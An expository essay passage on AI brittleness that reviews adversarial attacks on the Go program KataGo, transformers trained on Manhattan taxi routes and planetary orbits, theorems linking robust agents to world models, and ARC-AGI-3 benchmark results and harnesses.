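KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search follows promising moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not examined, evaluates that position with the network, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a visit, and the program looks ahead more when it is allowed more visits.

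KataGo's network learned from games against itself, as the chess network did, and its estimates of the chance of winning come from the results of those games.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's network alone plays like a weak professional. Beyond about 128 visits per move, KataGo is better than the best human players. At 512 visits, it is more than 600 rating points above the top human player, a gap at which it should win about 97 per cent of games.

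### Training an opponent to find a flaw

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained a second network, the adversary, over about a million games against the frozen program. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to generate KataGo's replies. The researchers could give that network any position and read its output, but they didn't use its weights. The adversary started by playing randomly against weak early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

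The first adversary won because KataGo, playing without search, would pass when it rated itself far ahead, even if the scoring rules at that moment favoured the adversary. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, so the adversary could then pass and win. Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different strategy.

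This second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the unpatched program, it won 97 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million. The last two figures are rough because the samples are small. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

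The adversary is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also put it on a public server, where it played people more than 2,300 times in a month and earned a beginner's rank. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary. The adversary must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo, because a generally stronger player would beat novices too.

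### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The strategy has four stages:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks lost.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, analysed a typical game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary started the inner group on move 20 and the outer encirclement on move 74. KataGo could still have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimate stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed one move before the capture.

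The search fails to prevent this because it can't play every line to the end, so it relies on the network's estimates and mostly follows moves that the network rates highly. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search tends not to explore the lines in which the ring dies.

More search helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the losing mistake. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But after further training against deeper search, the adversary set its traps earlier, and the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, even a billion visits produced a losing move.

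Pelrine learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the same public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, though a professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He beat another program, Leela Zero, too, so the flaw is not confined to KataGo. The adversary won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero without having trained against it.

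### Attempts to remove the flaw

In December 2022 Wu began using positions with such rings to start a small share of KataGo's training games, at first about 0.08 per cent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against a version of KataGo that used search. After Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 search visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions with this defence and tried two other defences. In one, they spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, so each layer mainly combines information from nearby points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might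 fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, whose layers can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans.

The table shows how well new adversaries did against each defence. The last column compares the computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier version it started from, with the computation used to train the program it attacked.

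| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| The same version | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| More such positions, May 2024 version | Attack with a larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
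| The same program | Adversary trained separately from the series | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

Training KataGo on an attack worked well against that attack. Wu added positions from the first two attacks in the table to KataGo's training, and their win rates against the May 2024 version fell to 3 per cent and zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary with the larger ring with 293 days of computation on one graphics processor, compared with more than 41,000 for KataGo. KataGo's training did not carry over reliably from one ring shape to the next, whereas a person who can defend against one ring can defend against them all.

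The gift attack exploits a different flaw from the one involving rings. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would need to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The network makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves the rule forbids.

The nine-round defence weakened the program in ordinary play, and the 2022 version of KataGo won 66 per cent of games against it. The defence was also slow, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method called MADRID as a fast way to find situations in which a game-playing agent fails, without training an adversary or knowing how the agent works. MADRID might reduce the computation needed to find attacks.

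The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution is the cause. Even without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. The high figure in the last column partly reflects the transformer's short training, and retraining the adversary took less computation than training the transformer. Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might solve the problem, but they consider self-play a more likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the work, adds that the strategic structure of Go may contribute.

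These win rates do not cover every later version of KataGo, because Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that Wu began releasing in May 2024. Researchers still use the program to study ordinary games, for example in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026).

### Worst-case and ordinary change

Whether KataGo counts as robust depends on who or what chooses the conditions. Let p(s) be the probability of meeting situation s in ordinary use, and f(s) the chance of failing in it. Then:

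average failure = Σ p(s) × f(s)

worst-case failure = the largest f(s)

Suppose a dangerous ring appears in one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo loses every game with one. That would raise its average loss rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, but an opponent that can produce such a ring in every game would beat it every time.

Ordinary distribution shift changes p(s) for reasons unrelated to the system's weaknesses, as when the owner of a robot vacuum buys a dark rug. An adversary chooses conditions because the system fails in them. Good results after an ordinary shift are therefore weak evidence about the worst case, though a worst-case failure may never matter in ordinary use.

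Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard based on human ability. A program fails it if, at some point in a game, a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably get a much better result. KataGo fails because an amateur would capture the small inner group before the ring was in danger.

### What the failure implies about the parts

The Go case supports the brittleness argument better than the relabelled puzzles do. The rules, the board and the aim stay the same, and only the opponent's style changes. KataGo plans explicitly and examines far more positions than a person could, but it loses from positions that a competent amateur reads correctly. None of the repairs that Tseng and colleagues tested held up against a new adversary, whereas changing the names in a puzzle hardly affects the newest language models' performance.

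One reply is that few agents of any kind have faced a test this harsh. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before them. A similar search might well find blind spots in a human champion, but no one can play a million games against her while keeping her from learning.

The reply has limits, because the ring strategy does not work on people. Beginners beat the adversary on the public server. It had not trained against them, but Leela Zero lost some games to an adversary that had not trained against it either. A person who lost to the ring would also watch for it in the next game, while a program with frozen weights can keep losing to it indefinitely. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending the program by updating it while its adversaries are still learning. That would give KataGo a form of lifelong learning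 without giving any of its parts a goal.

Living bodies face opponents that adapt to their weaknesses. Viruses evolve ways to enter cells and make them produce more viruses, so having agential parts does not protect a body from exploitation. Those parts may even help the virus, which depends on the cell's own machinery. A fair comparison would have to compare KataGo's adversary with threats like viruses, as well as with the injuries that flatworms and tadpoles survive.

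The other reply is that the fault lies in how the network judges large groups. Wu suspects that the network passes information round the ring and cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for a fault specific to rings. When they broke the ring by changing a stone or two, while keeping the best move and the likely winner the same, the network's evaluation changed dramatically. The difference was concentrated in a few sets of numbers in one layer, and training on ring positions had altered the same ones. These results locate a symptom but do not establish that double counting is the cause.

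If Wu is right, avoiding the error doesn't require parts with goals. A short conventional program can count a ring's liberties correctly by listing the points it has already counted. Wu fixed an older weakness in a similar way. Go programs often misread ladders, long chases across the board whose outcome may depend on a distant stone, so he gave KataGo a separate procedure that works them out. But someone has to know about a flaw before they can write a fix like this, and the fix doesn't help with other flaws that haven't been found yet.

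The Go results therefore give the middle claim an example of brittleness but little evidence about its cause. Self-play, frozen weights and faulty counting could each explain the failure, and no experiment compared KataGo with a program whose parts had goals.

The weak claim has somewhat more support. Novices can learn to avoid the ring from a brief explanation, whereas KataGo needed several hundred million further training steps before the original adversary's win rate fell sharply. But a novice also has language and years of experience with loops and enclosures, so being made of living cells is only one possible reason for the difference.

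## A route-finding model that fails when streets close

KataGo lost to an opponent that had trained for a million games to beat it, but ordinary disturbances can also expose brittleness. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks to give taxi directions in Manhattan and then forced the taxis off their chosen routes (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024).

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each training example lists a starting point, a destination, the compass direction of every move and an end marker. The networks are transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They learned only to predict the next item in these lists, without access to the map.

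The researchers trained separate networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths between two points; "noisy" shortest paths, calculated after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic; and random walks, in which the taxi wanders before it arrives.

The models produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of trips between new pairs of points, depending on the model. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Nearly every move the models predicted was legal, meaning that a street left the intersection in that direction.

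### An impossible street map

A model with no knowledge at all can still score highly on single moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Connect Four, in which players can drop a disc into any of seven columns that is not full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

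They therefore tested longer stretches of route. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination also have the same valid continuations. They sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network also accepted them after the other. The shortest-path network passed for 10 per cent of the places tested, the noisy-path network for 5 per cent and the random-walk network for 50 per cent.

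They also reconstructed the map that the random-walk network's directions implied. They sampled 6,400 trips and drew whatever streets the trips required, using real streets wherever possible. The resulting map contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. They then added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, and reconstructed a map from those. This second map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

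### Forced detours

To simulate detours, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's move with another legal move chosen at random. The destination was always still reachable. The table gives the percentage of trips that were still valid.

| Chance of a forced move at each step | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 52 | 99 |
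| 10% | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 74 |

The shortest-path routes used in training average about 38 moves. With a 1 per cent chance of a forced move at each step, about a third of trips that long include at least one. The network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so a single forced move was probably enough to make most of those trips fail. This is brittleness in the strict sense, because the streets and the destination stay the same.

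The random-walk network handled detours far better, even though its parts had no more goals than those of the other two. It did poorly only when forced moves were very frequent. When the researchers chose the move the network rated least likely, instead of a random one, its success rate at the 75 per cent setting fell to 51 per cent.

Wandering routes may explain the difference, since shortest paths contain no examples of recovering from a bad turn. The random-walk network was also trained on more routes (91 million, compared with 31 million noisy paths and 2.9 million shortest paths) and was much larger than the shortest-path network. Size alone cannot explain the result, because the noisy-path network was as large as the random-walk network and did worst.

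The board game Othello provides a similar comparison. A network trained on championship games produced valid games 5 per cent of the time when each move had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced at random. One trained on artificial games, which include many moves that no expert would make, did so 97 per cent of the time.

### A good map and a lost position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute the conclusion that the random-walk network has an incoherent map. They examined the same network's internal activity and found a distinct pattern for almost every intersection. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position on new trips at least 90 per cent of the time.

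To test whether the network uses the patterns, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's true position with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network chose, in more than half of the trials, the move that would be right from the substituted position. They also trained a probe to read from the network's activity where a given move would lead, and it was right 89 per cent of the time for intersections left out of its training.

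The network represents the direction of the destination separately, in what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23 per cent of distant destinations, down from 94 per cent. Following the streets and finding a route to the destination are therefore partly separate abilities in this network.

Beckmann and colleagues give a different explanation for the failures. The network packs the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activity, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, noise can make another intersection's pattern stronger than the correct one, and the network then picks a move that would be legal at that other intersection. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go.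 Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the total in ordinary trips and 5.4 per cent in a test with more distant destinations, where they accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal moves. Repeated detours also put the taxi in these unfamiliar situations.

Strengthening the pattern for the correct intersection after every move raised the success rate on the hardest detours from 63 to 72 per cent. That supports the diagnosis, but more than a quarter of these trips still failed. The repair also requires someone outside the network to track the taxi's actual location.

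By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17 per cent in the noisy-path network. Vafa and colleagues' own probe had found the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of examples for both, so the result depends partly on the method. A smaller random-walk network, with about as many weights as the shortest-path network, had as good a map as the large one and completed 78 per cent of the detour trips, so the choice of training routes is an even likelier explanation than network size.

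### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict well without learning the rule that produced its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer trained on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. When it predicted a planet's position a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

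Isaac Newton's law explains such orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

If the network had learned something equivalent, it should have needed only a little extra training to predict the force on a planet. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used a search program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not include the distance. A simple method with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

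A light planet and a slightly heavier one follow almost the same path around a star, so the path hardly reveals the planet's mass. One could therefore object that the test requires information the orbits don't contain. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test orbit, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed in much the same way.

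The researchers tried a smaller version of the experiment on three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and 10 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but the experiment covered only five solar systems per model, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

The same study found that Othello networks tend to treat different positions alike if the same next moves are legal in each. Vafa and colleagues think this suggests that the networks learn only as much about the board as they need to predict a legal move. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, which had similar patterns for intersections with the same exits. But the network also distinguished the intersections within each group. They argue that the grouping makes the network more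 robust, because confusing two intersections with the same exits does not lead to an illegal move.

The orbit network only makes predictions, so its failure concerns what it learned, not how well it acts. The failure also does not show that parts without goals cannot represent gravity. Lemos and colleagues (2023), cited by Vafa and colleagues, built Newton's laws of motion into a different kind of network and recovered the law of gravity from orbital data.

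### What robustness to change requires

These experiments raise the question of whether a robust agent needs a world model or could rely on a large enough stock of habits. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, habits that work well enough contain a world model.

The paper describes the surroundings as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and its utility *U* depends on the decision and the surroundings. A shift σ changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. Shifts can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability *q* and another with 1 − *q*. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy.

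Suppose that the agent's regret is at most δ after every such shift:

E[U under the agent's policy for σ] ≥ E[U under the best policy for σ] − δ

The theorem states that one can then calculate an approximate causal model from the agent's policies alone. If P(v | c) is the true probability that a variable has the value *v* when its direct causes have the values *c*, and P′(v | c) is the calculated probability, then:

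|P′(v | c) − P(v | c)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error limit γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. An imperfect agent's choices may also fail to reveal some weak causal links.

The main assumptions are:

- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- Its decision does not change the surroundings in ways that affect its utility. Diagnosing a patient fits this condition, but driving a taxi does not.
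- No single policy is best in all possible surroundings.
- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes.
- The numbers are not so finely balanced that a variable's effects on expected utility cancel out.

The proof depends on finding the exact mixture of shifts at which the agent switches from one decision to another. As a small example that is not from the paper, suppose a gardener chooses between boots and shoes without seeing the path. She scores 1 if she wears boots on a wet path or shoes on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. We want to know *p*, the probability that a running sprinkler wets the path.

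We tell her that we will turn the sprinkler on and, with probability *q*, also cover the path. The path will then be wet with probability (1 − *q*) × *p*, and she should wear boots if this is above one half. If she changes from boots to shoes at *q* = 0.375, then 0.625 × *p* = 0.5, so *p* = 0.8. If we know only that her regret never exceeds 0.05, she might change when the chance of a wet path is anywhere between 0.475 and 0.525, so *p* could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84.

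Repeating the questions with the sprinkler forced off shows whether the sprinkler affects the path at all. A gardener who had only noticed that sprinklers and wet paths go together could not answer these questions reliably, because rain might be wetting the path while a timer turns on the sprinkler.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out a good policy after any such shift. A later paper, which *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites, extends the main result to tasks where the agent's decision changes its surroundings.

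### What reaching many goals requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents that act over many steps. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them, and that it can get from any state to any other. P is the fixed probability that an action in one state leads to a given next state.

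The agent receives goals made of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P′ with a limited error:

|P′ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Longer goals and a lower failure rate δ both make the estimate more accurate. For single-step goals, n − 1 is zero and the formula sets no limit on the error, so an agent that only acts for the next moment may not need a world model.

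The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7, but we don't know that probability. For each *k*, we offer the robot a choice between the goal that the door opens at most *k* times in ten pushes and the goal that it opens more than *k* times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A perfect robot chooses "more than" up to *k* = 6 and "at most" from *k* = 7. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives us an estimate of 0.7.

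Each push takes two steps of the goal, one for the action and one for its result, and the first choice takes one more, so *n* is 21 for ten pushes. The theorem then guarantees an error of at most about 0.14 for a perfect robot. With 100 pushes, the limit falls to about 0.05.

This theorem comes closer to the taxi's situation, because every turn changes where the taxi is. In a city where each move has only one possible result, P is always 0 or 1 and the error limit is zero. One could therefore read the exact street map from the policy of an agent that could reach all sufficiently long goals there. The taxi networks accept only one destination, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything around them.

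### A rival diagnosis of brittleness

Neither theorem sets any condition on the agent's parts. Richens and Everitt stress that their result holds regardless of how an agent is trained or built, so it applies to both an animal made of cells and a program made of weights. Deriving the middle claim from these theorems requires the further premise that parts without goals cannot hold an accurate world model. The random-walk taxi network is evidence against that premise, at least for a world as simple as a street map.

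The theorems suggest instead that some systems are brittle because their world models are poor. The shortest-path network fits this explanation. It seems to have learned very little of the street map, and it failed after the first wrong turn. Networks trained on more varied routes did much better, even though nobody had given their parts goals.

A poor world model cannot be the only cause of brittleness, however. The theorems show that a sufficiently robust agent has a good model, but they don't show that an agent with a good model is robust. The random-walk network has a good map and still gets lost. Richens and Everitt's converse result shows only that someone could work out a good policy from the model. A system may be unable to do this, or may apply the model to the wrong place.

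"World model" also has a weak meaning in these theorems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is ambiguous and that one can view even a policy for choosing actions as containing a world model. Here, an outsider can calculate the model by questioning the agent about a huge range of situations. The agent need not have a separate map inside it or be able to use the information for anything else. A lookup table with a good answer for every shift would satisfy the first theorem, although no real machine could store one for a complicated world. Limited memory and computation might force a real agent to use something more compact, but the theorems do not address this.

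The first theorem also requires extreme robustness. It covers agents that cope with every shift of the specified kind, while real animals survive only some changes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less. Their shifts also leave the set of variables unchanged, so the theorem does not cover an agent that has to invent a concept for something entirely new, which is the case that matters most to Ngo.

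The theorems also don't specify how much experience or energy an agent needs to acquire its model, so they cannot be used to test the weak claim. (Bennett's bound does concern adaptation, but it limits the options available to a system and doesn't address the accuracy of a world model.) The taxi data suggest that an agent can need a lot of experience. The random walks passed along each street more than 400,000 times on average. A human driver learns a city from far fewer trips, although the driver, like the Go novices, starts with years of relevant experience.

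## Unfamiliar interactive games: ARC-AGI-3

The taxi networks always received a destination, and every trip took place in the same city. An agent in an unfamiliar setting may first have to find out what its actions do and what counts as success. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, tests whether AI systems can do this. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by Mike Knoop and François Chollet.

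*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games that each consist of a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 squares, with each square in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing happens between the player's turns, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. Players need only a basic grasp of objects, shapes and physics, and the idea that some things on the screen may pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

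Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps a further 55 for a competition. It made these private games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would be of limited help. A language model receives each screen as text and is told in a short prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

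### A bucket and a picture

One public game goes by the code cd82. The screen shows a bucket and, in the top left corner, a target picture. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the solution, which a new player has to work out roughly as follows:

1. Press the keys one at a time and watch what changes. One key turns the bucket.
2. Another key dips the bucket and applies paint.
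3. Which side gets the paint depends on how the bucket is turned.
4. The picture in the corner is the goal, so the player has to turn and dip the bucket until the painted pattern matches it.

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth action and had detected the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 misidentified the same game as a sand simulation or the colour-filling puzzle Flood-It.

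ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by these two models. Most often, the models identified what an action did but not the rule behind it. They also misidentified new games as old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. Completing a level could reinforce a wrong interpretation of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while treating a click as a way to teleport its character. It kept clicking in the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes.

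### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, and thinking between actions is free. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the AI system needs *a*, then:

level score = (h / a)²

A system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 therefore scores 1 per cent. This heavily penalises systems that try every option until something works. The foundation limits the credit for using fewer actions than a person and gives later levels more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system that completes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as a person, gets 25 per cent for each. Those levels count for 6/15 of the score, so it gets 10 per cent for the game.

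To set the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game. It ranked those who completed a level by their number of actions and took the median. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of each game's ten testers finished every level, not that most people can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

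### Six months of scores

The best model at the March 2026 launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the private games, according to the paper's April revision. A system that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and then stopped would have scored 6.7 per cent, so the leading models were failing almost from the start.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 around early June, and GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16 per cent for that model on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under comparable conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

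The foundation's previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, consists of grid puzzles that involve no actions. The winning team in its 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of them, and Claude Opus 5 solved 90.4 per cent in July 2026.

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation reworded the prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, to encourage models to carry notes from one action to the next. Because of the cost, it did not retest the six earlier models. Some of the first gains may therefore come from the new prompt, but the much larger rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent came after the change.

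Better models of the games seem to explain much of that rise. Opus 4.7 had never connected the bucket's position with the paint. Astra used its own shorthand to record the positions of objects in each game, the rules it had found and the next steps of its plan. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the guards' movements and a third to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

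### One model in two harnesses

On the same day, the foundation published a second result for Astra, 99.9 per cent. It used the same model but a different harness, the software that passes the model the screens and returns its actions.

Astra reasons privately before it acts. In the Standard harness, that reasoning is gone by the next action, and only the notes the model chose to write carry over. The foundation uses this same minimal harness for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next, and when the record grows too long, it replaces the older parts with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

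| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter on the lowest reasoning setting than without it on the highest. The runs with the adapter also cost less, because the model didn't have to work out the game again at every turn.

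OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with these two features. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. But memory does not fully explain Astra's success, because without the features Astra still scored far higher on the harder private games than Sol had scored with them on the public ones.

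The adapter stores and shortens text, which requires no goals. It adds something closer to lifelong learning, whose absence is one of the rival explanations for brittleness. Because the model's weights are fixed, it can keep what it learns about a game only in its notes or its retained reasoning. Discarding the reasoning after every action therefore loses much of what it has learned.

The gap could also count as brittleness, since the score falls by 36 points or more on the same games when only the harness changes. However, removing a system's memory damages the system itself, and a person who forgot every thought after each move would do badly too. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness is unfamiliar to them, and part of the drop may come from ordinary distribution shift.

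Not every harness improves a model so broadly. The foundation tested one that researchers at Duke University built while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0 with or without it. These uneven results resemble those of the old vision programs, whose hand-joined modules worked only in the conditions their makers had thought of. The adapter, by contrast, has no strategy for any game, and Astra uses the retained reasoning as it was trained to.

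In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet similarly accepts general settings that are available to every customer but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark. He concedes that comparisons between companies become harder when each uses its own settings. Software other than OpenAI's apparently helps too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 solved every level it played when it could search a log of the game and run code. The vendor reported this result itself, presumably on the public games, since outsiders cannot freely test on the private ones.

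One early harness, built by the company Symbolica AI, had parts that might count as agents. A main model assigned tasks to subagents, which played the game and reported back in short summaries. *ARC-AGI-3* says that this system solved all three public games available at the time. But the Duke harness, built around a single model, solved the same three. In both systems, the model didn't have to reread its whole history, which may be why both worked.

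### Two readings of the rise

The launch scores were what skeptics of AI systems' ability to handle new situations would have predicted. People with no training could work out the games, while models that wrote software and solved hard mathematics problems scored close to zero. Jaeger's prediction about problems that nobody has specified in advance also seemed to hold, because the models had to discover the goal themselves.

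Those scores did not establish brittleness in the strict sense, though, because the models had never mastered the games. The result on the second level of ka59 comes closer to establishing it, but that level required a mechanic the model had not needed on the first.

Part of the difficulty may also have been reading the screen. A language model has to find objects in thousands of numbers, while a person sees them at a glance. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. Its software gives the model a list of the objects on the screen, with guesses about what each one does and a quick way to check each guess. The foundation disagrees, pointing out that Opus 4.6 received the same kind of screen when it scored 97.1 per cent with the Duke harness. That score shows the model could read the screens of tr87 well enough,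 but not whether it could read those of bp35.

Models overcame most of the early failures within six months, with no known switch to architectures whose parts have goals. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. This improvement is strong evidence that the middle claim does not explain the launch scores.

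The scores are weaker evidence that the new models are robust, because they don't show how closely the models' training resembled the test. A developer could generate huge numbers of similar games to train a model on. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The private games guard against memorised solutions, but less so against training on similar games.

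If Astra had such training, its score shows skill within a family of games rather than an ability to cope with anything new. This would give little support to the middle claim, because wider training would have repaired the failures even though the parts still had no goals. To measure robustness, researchers would need to know what Astra trained on, or test it on games unlike any a developer could have anticipated.

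The results are mixed on the weak claim, which concerns how much experience and energy adaptation requires. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems in this respect. Astra therefore learned from less experience within a game than people did, although both had already learned a great deal before playing.

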